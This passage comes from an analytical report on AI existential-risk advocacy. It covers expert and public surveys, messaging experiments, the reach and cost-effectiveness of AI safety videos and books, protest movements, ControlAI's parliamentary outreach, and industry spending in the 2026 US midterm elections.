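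*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also found that experts were hard to persuade. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after the reading, including one about whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

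Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those who did may have been more interested in AI safety than most.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. Field's own experiment gives little evidence that reading more would change sceptics' minds, though participants read only a few pages, which is a poor test of what months of study would do.

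### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this argument and asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. All three took place in the United States, and one also included Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Everyone then rated whether AI could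 cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People considered present harms more likely than existential risks whichever headlines they saw.

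The second experiment did find some evidence of distraction. People who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could be chance. The results suggest that a few headlines don't make people care much less about present harms, though they could have a small effect.

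*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. If Hoes had a bias, it was probably towards finding that existential risk distracts people from other worries about AI, which makes the result more believable.

The experiments don't settle the argument about institutions. A person can rate both dangers highly, but a legislature has limited time and a funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require studying hearings, laws and grants. The experiments are more relevant to a campaigner choosing what to put in a leaflet, because they suggest that mentioning extinction won't stop readers caring about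 deepfakes or jobs.

### Everyday harms or plain speaking

Trippenbach and colleagues defend starting with everyday harms. They argue that separate worries can combine into one political demand, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security did as "the environment". A public outcry over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, outside audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. Transformer quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First as saying that people worried about economic problems may still believe in Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

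The public seems willing to regulate both kinds of harm. Toscano and Stone found that 70% of voters would impose major penalties on a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% would do so if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. In a randomised experiment, voters in both parties were more likely to support a candidate who wanted to make companies liable for harm to children. No candidate in the experiment talked about extinction, so it can't show whether that message would win more votes than liability for harm to children.

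But a message about jobs may create demand for policies that do nothing about losing control of AI. The sample script in Blue Rose's presentation promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and protected housing, paid for by taxing corporations and billionaires. A government could do all of that without limiting how fast companies build superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that campaigns about everyday harms could lead only to symbolic measures such as age limits on chatbots.

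The same script opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF, a technology think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis, and accuses Blue Rose of testing how well a false claim wins votes. ITIF has its own agenda and thinks technology that replaces workers generally raises living standards, but it is right about the figure. Although AI may eventually replace most jobs, the script presents an extreme forecast as the standard one.

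In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes a broader complaint about organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. Campaigns routinely test their messages, so the testing proves little by itself, but Ng's complaint shows how easily opponents can present a message about jobs as a trick when the organisation behind it is mainly worried about something else.

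In *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Leahy and Gabe describe meeting many people who wanted AGI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder so that others would take them seriously. They say that hiding one's beliefs in this way is lying. One reader wasn't convinced that every breach of their preferred norm is a lie. That seems right, since a person who supports a modest law because it would help, and who answers honestly when asked what they really want, has not lied.

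It is different if a campaigner repeats a claim they believe is false. Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, refuses to go along with common misconceptions about data centres and the environment, even though those misconceptions turn people against AI companies. He thinks opposition to data centres is a good opportunity to get more people thinking about AI but is unlikely to make AI safer on its own.

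Soares thinks plain speaking is also more effective. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests raised only modest dangers, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that the process could start within three years. Soares argues that listeners notice when someone is embarrassed by a belief, and treat it as embarrassing too.

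Soares's other evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. The book's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes that statement, by the retired general Jack Shanahan, who doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction but accepts that this may be a failure of imagination. Soares admits that the sample is filtered. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and few famous people answered his emails.

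Soares also describes a disagreement with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted the bill to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He concedes that what happened fits both views.

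Much of the disagreement comes from evidence about different audiences. The surveys that favor messages about everyday harms tested short texts on ordinary Americans and Britons, while Soares's evidence comes from officials and prominent people who had time for a dinner or a book. The surveys are therefore a better guide for someone writing a leaflet, and Soares's advice is probably better for someone briefing a senator.

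A campaign can also use both messages openly. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised a possible catastrophe. That order lets campaigners start with what listeners already care about without hiding their own fears. Engagious didn't test the reverse order, so the order may have had little to do with the script's success. A better test would randomly assign people to hear everyday harms first, extinction first, or something unrelated, and check a month later whether they had contacted a representative and what they had asked for.

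## What videos, books and films reach, and at what cost

Videos, books and films about AI risk have reached millions of people, mostly through YouTube. Channel owners can see how many people watched and for how long, but hardly anyone has measured what viewers and readers did afterwards.

### How many people they reach

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, many of them for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He mostly talks to the camera about technical ideas. Rational Animations turns similar ideas into cartoons. By 2026, Drew Spartz's channel AI Species had about 300,000 subscribers and the animation channel Siliconversations had about 150,000, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*.

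80,000 Hours started AI in Context, a video channel with a presenter, film sets and professional lighting, in 2025. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development speeds up until people either lose control of it or agree to slow down. The second explained how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* reports that by December 2025 the first video had been viewed 8.9 million times and watched for 1.4 million hours, and the second had been viewed 2.7 million times and watched for 419,000 hours. Staff had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

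View counts for newer videos aren't comparable with these. Since 24 August 2026, according to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* (2026), YouTube has counted a public view as soon as the first frame plays, so the total may now include people who left almost immediately.

Far more people have come across the *AI 2027* scenario through other people's videos than through the original, a long text on a website. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched its authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project* notes that Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario.

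Books reach fewer people but keep their attention for longer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction, and number 8 for hardcovers (*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*). A place on the list depends on how other books sell that week, so it doesn't measure readership. If 50,000 people each spent five hours on the book, that would be 15 million minutes of reading, compared with 84 million minutes of viewing for AI in Context's first video. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and possibly free copies, which might increase the book's effect on each reader.

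*The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in 786 American cinemas in March 2026. It follows Roher, who is about to become a father, as he questions people including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The film took about $1.27 million in cinemas, half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. If tickets averaged $12, about 106,000 people saw it, for a total of 11 million viewing minutes. Even with a major distributor, it had a much smaller cinema audience than a successful YouTube video, though more people have presumably watched it at home.

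### Minutes per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which channels give donors the most for their money. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds some of these videos, and Abramovitch makes grants through it. Their formula is:

Adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

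They took views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch a third of a video on average, unless the creator supplied better data. The cost includes the creator's unpaid time at a market salary, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. The other three factors are matters of judgment:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent. Most values should be between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
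- **Fidelity** is how much a minute of the video conveys, compared with a minute of an average Miles video. Someone who would trade ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles should give it 0.1.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the person scoring the video wants viewers to hear. A donor who mainly wants people to change careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one calling for AI companies to go faster.

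Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best included AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast with sponsors. Rational Animations ranked eighth, mainly because it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

For comparison, they estimated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube ads. A 30-second Super Bowl ad costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people. That is also about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if American viewers count three times as much as the average person.

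These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage over advertising, because the channels' 150 to 300 includes all the quality factors and advertising's 8 includes none. Before any adjustment, Miles's channel produced 32 minutes per dollar by their figures, about four times as many as advertising. People who choose a video probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end, but that advantage is hard to quantify.

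The basic data were also unreliable. Miles replied that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes, not 32 million, and his AI videos on Computerphile for about 97 million more. He also thought he had received only about $300,000, while the study had put his costs at $1 million. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include earnings Miles had given up. Depending on which figures one accepts, Miles's work produced from 46 to 479 minutes of viewing per dollar, and the higher figure excludes what Computerphile spent.

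Cognitive Revolution's estimated cost-effectiveness depends heavily on the value placed on its host's time. Abramovitch and Chen counted $750,000 in costs over two years, including $250,000 a year for the host, and subtracted $500,000 in revenue, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If they had valued the host's time at $150,000 a year, the net cost would have been $50,000 and the podcast would have looked five times as cost-effective.

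### How much the quality factors matter

A short film called *Writing Doom* shows how the formula works. Suzy Shepherd wrote and made it, and it won a $20,000 prize. It is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views when a reader of the study suggested including it. If people watched a third of it on average, and the prize is taken as its cost, the result before adjustment is:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ ÷ $20,000 = 228 minutes per dollar

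Nobody has established that $20,000 covered Shepherd's expenses and time. If the true cost was $40,000, the result would be 114. The quality factors can change the result much more than that.

| Assumptions about the film | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average people, as informative as Miles, ideal message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 228 |
| More valuable viewers, half as informative | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 456 |
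| The same, but a message the donor values half as much | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 228 |
| Casual viewers who learn little | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 23 |
| An audience like the one the study assumed for Miles | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2,738 |

The last result is 120 times the one above it, though the film and the number of viewers are the same. The study's own weights varied just as widely. The product of Abramovitch's three factors was 12 for Miles, about 2.4 for Cognitive Revolution and 0.1 for TikTok clips by Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and interviews about AI safety.

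Trazzi objected to both the weight and the data for his clips. The study had originally given them 18 minutes of viewing per dollar before weighting. With his corrected viewing time and Abramovitch's estimate of the cost, the figure rose to 160, five times the study's figure for Miles. Under Abramovitch's weights, Miles would get 379 weighted minutes per dollar and Trazzi 16. Trazzi thought his clips deserved a weight of about 1, which would return them to about 160, partly because most of the viewing time came from clips several minutes long and most of his viewers were over 35.

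Abramovitch defended the high weight for Miles. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is some evidence that Miles has influenced valuable people, but Abramovitch found most of them at Mox, a San Francisco workspace popular with people in the field, and at a local social event. People who watched Miles and did nothing further were unlikely to be there. Miles had also been making videos about AI safety for years before most of the other channels existed.

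Abramovitch accepts that the weights are subjective and invites readers to use their own. The formula is therefore a reasonable way for a donor to work out what their views imply, but it can't resolve disagreements between donors about whom to reach.

### Whether minutes are worth counting

The formula gives equal weight to a thousand people watching for one minute and ten people watching for 100 minutes. Michael Dickens, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's study, argued that a viewer's first minute probably matters much more than their hundredth, and he recalculated the ranking using views instead of minutes.

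| Channel | Views per dollar |
|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 |
| AI in Context | 36 |
| AI Species | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 |
| Robert Miles | 7 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 1 |

The TikTok clips, which the study had ranked poorly, are now far ahead. Some of these figures are also wrong. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole channel, and that the podcast had only about 1 million.

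Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, but wasn't sure about 4 million. This implies that he values an hour at about 17 to 25 times as much as two minutes. The formula values it at 30 times as much, so by his own judgment it somewhat favours long videos. Spartz supported him by noting that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video. Advertisers have a good reason to find out which viewers act, though buying a product is very different from changing careers.

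The study also leaves out channels that failed, so it doesn't show how often videos succeed, which a donor deciding whether to fund a new channel needs to know. AI in Context's first video got 525 minutes per dollar at its final cost of about $160,000. If it had drawn only 50,000 views, the most its staff had hoped for, it would have got about 3 minutes per dollar, worse than buying advertisements. The host of Doom Debates complained that the study undervalues young channels, because their value lies mostly in future growth. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict it.

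More views aren't always better, either. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' retrospective objected that the first video suggested most experts agreed with *AI 2027*, although 76% of experts in a 2025 survey thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. Many of those experts may have changed their minds since, but viewers who notice such a mistake could reasonably trust the channel less.

### What viewers do next

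*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposes measuring videos by the actions they lead to instead of the minutes people watch. Its best example is a Siliconversations video that asked people to email their representatives about AI, using a tool that takes 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with the same campaign group, ControlAI, that had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. At the Siliconversations rate, it would have led to 35,000.

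Trazzi thinks the difference is that Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to write, instead of leaving a link below a general explanation. The channels' different audiences may also matter. An email that takes 17 seconds shows much less commitment than a new career, and Trazzi accepts that counting immediate actions would undervalue videos that start someone on a change taking years. He suggests adding factors for originality and for work that other creators neglect, but these would make the formula even more subjective.

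The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, responded to the study with figures on how many people had changed their beliefs. In the group's surveys, an average of 22% of people came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching something, and still did later. The group used these results and audience figures to estimate that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. That estimate is probably far too high, because the audience figures come mostly from circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a particular article in it.

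Career changes could matter more than all of this. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* credits Miles with inspiring dozens of career changes. If 24 of them would not have happened without him, each cost between $12,500 and $42,000, depending on which estimate of his costs is used. That is similar to Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher for AI Safety Camp. But nobody has published a list of these people or checked what they would have done without his videos.

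A popular video needs very few recruits to justify its cost. If AI in Context's first video led six people to change careers, or one for every 1.5 million views, it would have cost less than $30,000 per recruit. A survey of viewers could not detect an effect that small. Courses and fellowships could instead ask applicants what first interested them in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours could check whether applications to its advice service rose after each video.

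80,000 Hours says it doesn't have good data on who watches its videos or whether the videos change what viewers do. Staff guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a 300th of an hour reading its website. At 11 cents per hour watched, the first video therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. Staff consider even $33 good value compared with their other programmes, but say they aren't sure what to ask viewers to do.

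Some works do give readers a next step. The *AI 2027* website recommends the Horizon Fellowship, MATS, a governance course, and a fellowship at the research institute RAND. One reader turned down a well-paid consulting job, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety, and later worked with Chen to start a fellowship for video makers.

### Training more video makers

That programme, the Frame Fellowship, took 11 of more than 150 applicants for eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026. Fellows got money, studio space and advice from people such as Miles and Spartz. They made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Organisations in the field later gave funding or contracts to 60% of the fellows. Some fellows used their audiences to organise protests or build tools for contacting policymakers.

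The second round had 14 fellows and ran for ten weeks, from September to November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* lists a former CNBC correspondent, an award-winning investigative journalist and a software engineer leaving Oracle to make technical explainers. Several planned to work with existing organisations. One was to help MATS attract more applicants, so it would be fairly easy to check whether her work led to anything beyond views.

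Another approach is to pay many small creators for a few videos each. A funding proposal on Manifund, for $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos, projected 11 to 14 million views. That works out to $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for advertising. The project was also meant to produce data on which kinds of content work. This data would be worth more than the extra views if the creators tracked what viewers did.

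## How concern is turned into political pressure

People who are worried about AI but don't plan to change careers can write to a legislator, sign a petition, join a local group, march, or give money to a campaign or candidate. A few have gone on hunger strike or blocked the doors of AI companies. Their demands depend a lot on which group they join.

### What the groups want

PauseAI, an international group that started in 2023, suggests that people with five minutes share posts, people with an hour write letters or hand out leaflets, and people with five hours protest or meet politicians. In the United States, the volunteers who lead its local groups give 5 to 10 hours a week, according to PauseAI US. PauseAI's *Email builder* provides a template letter asking politicians to start negotiating a treaty on the computing power used to train AI.

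| Group | What supporters do | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Email and meet politicians, run local groups, march | A treaty to pause the most advanced AI until it can be made safe |
| ControlAI | Send messages to legislators with online tools | A worldwide ban on developing superintelligence |
| Stop AI | Civil disobedience, such as blocking company offices | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
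| Stop the AI Race | March on AI companies | A promise from each chief executive to pause if all the others do |
| Pull the Plug | March and hold public discussions | Citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops |
| Encode | Lobby for particular bills | State and federal safety laws |

Encode, which began as a youth organisation, has the most modest demands. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, and SB 53, a narrower safety law that passed in 2025.

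Stop the AI Race asks executives to promise that their companies will stop if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. The promise is conditional because no company wants to stop alone. Making it gives up nothing to competitors, so an executive who blames the race on competition would find it awkward to refuse. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) says he joined a march in July because he admired this demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. But the condition also covers Chinese companies, so every American chief executive could make the promise and never have to keep it.

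Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 to demand a freeze on AI development. In January 2026 a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". The group's website cites this remark, but Financial Express (2026) reports that the companies have not responded directly to its demand. Trazzi doesn't count such remarks as commitments.

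### The size of the marches

| Date | City | Main organisers | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | 300 at its peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 to 400 |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
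| December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The first two figures come from Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, which also gives Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day in February, including a discussion after the march. For March, Stop The AI Race's sign-up page lists 189 people as having gone. Financial Express put the July march at about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gave about half that, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle. For November, Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" and ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) reported roughly 1,000.

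Turnout has clearly grown, but it is tiny compared with the number of people who say they are worried. Quinnipiac found that 73% of American adults, or about 195 million people, are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if 400 people marched in July, that is one marcher for every half a million worried adults. Most of those adults live far from San Francisco, but if the Bay Area's roughly six million adults are as worried as the rest of the country, about one in 11,000 of the worried people there marched.

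Aleesa Carbo, a MATS fellow who marched in July, thought protests alone may not be enough but could encourage people to contact their representatives. None of the organisers has published figures on whether marchers do so.

### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners for many causes cite a rule that a movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population takes part. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied hundreds of violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 and compared their outcomes with their peak participation. In the original data, no campaign that passed 3.5% had failed. That is about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in Britain. Even if 1,000 people marched in November, a British movement would need 2,400 times as many.

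But the campaigns Chenoweth studied were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They often succeeded because soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders. A group that wants a law on AI needs votes in a legislature, and even a large crowd may not produce them. Chenoweth has also found exceptions to the rule, including Bahrain's uprising in 2011, and describes it as a pattern in past cases rather than a guarantee of success. Most of the successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

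British climate campaigns show that the number of participants can be a poor predictor of political influence. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a climate law. That was about 0.3% of the population, less than a tenth of Chenoweth's threshold, yet the government announced a climate bill 18 months later and it became law in 2008. Greenpeace collected slightly more pledges from voters in 2023, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that Greenpeace had only modest contact with Parliament. The Big Ask had a specific law for people to request, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and a public that already accepted climate change.

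In a democracy, political pressure also depends on where concerned people live and whether they will change their vote. A legislator has reason to fear the 2% of voters who care most about AI if the race is likely to be decided by one percentage point, but those voters can do little in a safe seat.

### Insiders or a mass movement

For most of its history, the AI safety field tried to influence governments through experts and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with several successes, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its rules. Officials face little political risk in reversing such policies if few voters would notice.

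Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, concluded in a 2025 report that most AI advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks AI campaigners can learn from the variety of tactics in the climate movement. Some climate groups made the idea of a climate emergency mainstream, while others ran local campaigns, bought shares in energy companies to press for change, or helped elect green candidates. Rogers thinks the variety worked because the groups all wanted to slow and reverse global heating. She isn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on a single goal.

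Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, wants to keep that from happening to AI "at all costs". It may be too late, since concern about AI has been rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. A mass movement would recruit mostly people who are already worried, which could make the division worse.

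The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement. He expects it to reduce the subject to slogans, push for unworkable policies, and damage the reputation of serious organisations by associating them with protesters who look like cranks. Rogers replies that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. That may be true, but a movement can adopt a bad policy even if most of its members understand the issue well. The Big Ask avoided much of this problem by asking the public to support a fairly well-defined law, and AI campaigners could do the same.

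Insiders have also started to campaign in public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes three objections: China would not wait, the companies could simply stop if they meant it, and large companies might want regulation that keeps out competitors. Ordinary protesters, such as the bookkeeper who marched through London in December, know far less about the technology than insiders do and have no answer to the first objection either, but nobody can accuse them of protecting a market position.

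### Allies with other worries

The marches depend on people who oppose AI for reasons other than existential risk. In February, PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple talked about corporate power. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work. Scott Alexander estimated that about half of the people at Trazzi's protests came from AI safety circles and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*).

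Pull the Plug aims to build this kind of coalition. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion started it in late 2025. *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (News, 2026) reports that Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported its December march, and that people fighting local data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. Marchers called for AI regulation and a halt to building data centres.

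In November, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) attributes these results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company refused by one town can usually build its data centre in another, but enough refusals might make computing scarcer and slow AI a little.

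PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. This rule makes sense for a coalition because a legislator who receives 1,000 letters asking for the same treaty doesn't need to know why each person wants it.

### Getting legislators to sign

The best records of contact with politicians come from ControlAI. In December 2024 it began writing to British legislators it didn't know, offering to brief them on extinction risk. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that two staff members led most of the early meetings. They asked the legislators to sign a statement, and later encouraged them to speak publicly and propose laws.

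By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed. About half of those who didn't already support the campaign signed after a briefing, though legislators who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than the rest. Only about three staff worked on this.

The analysis by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. But ControlAI's total includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so counting only MPs reduces its total to about 46 and changes the comparison.

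| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It had a harder job, because most MPs had opinions about Europe and the climate long before those campaigns began, while only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI started. The people who made the ranking belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

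People could also sign ControlAI's British statement without wanting to ban anything. The text mentions the extinction warnings, describes superintelligence as a threat to security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, went further and signed a letter in favour of a ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). If many of them had signed the earlier statement, their support for it was more than a courtesy after a meeting.

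The letter backed a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced that week to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both confirm. This is the clearest case of a campaign getting a bill it wrote introduced in a legislature. The government opposes the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. In March, Sobel and 11 other MPs had also proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

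ControlAI credits emails from constituents with far fewer signatures than briefings. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which it estimates led directly to 5 to 10 signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each signature, compared with about two briefings. But each email took less than a minute by ControlAI's figure, so 10,000 took supporters under 170 hours in total. The emails may also have made some legislators more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would not count.

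ControlAI has begun repeating the method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims that the organization's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where two of its staff testified. Their testimony makes some influence likely, but the committees might have held hearings anyway. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, by May.

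### Industry money

The analysis by lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies in official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The gap partly reflects ControlAI's focus on backbenchers. But in the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

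In the United States, the industry also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, opposes strict regulation. Its rival Public First supports more regulation and has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Much of the money on both sides therefore came from people who got rich from AI.

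| Group | Spending in 2026 | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |

These figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They are weak evidence of which side was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

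The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. Money may therefore not have decided the race, although people often describe the result as a victory for industry money.

The result also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October the group's only named Democratic funder said he wouldn't give again. The group also couldn't rely on the politicians it helped. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

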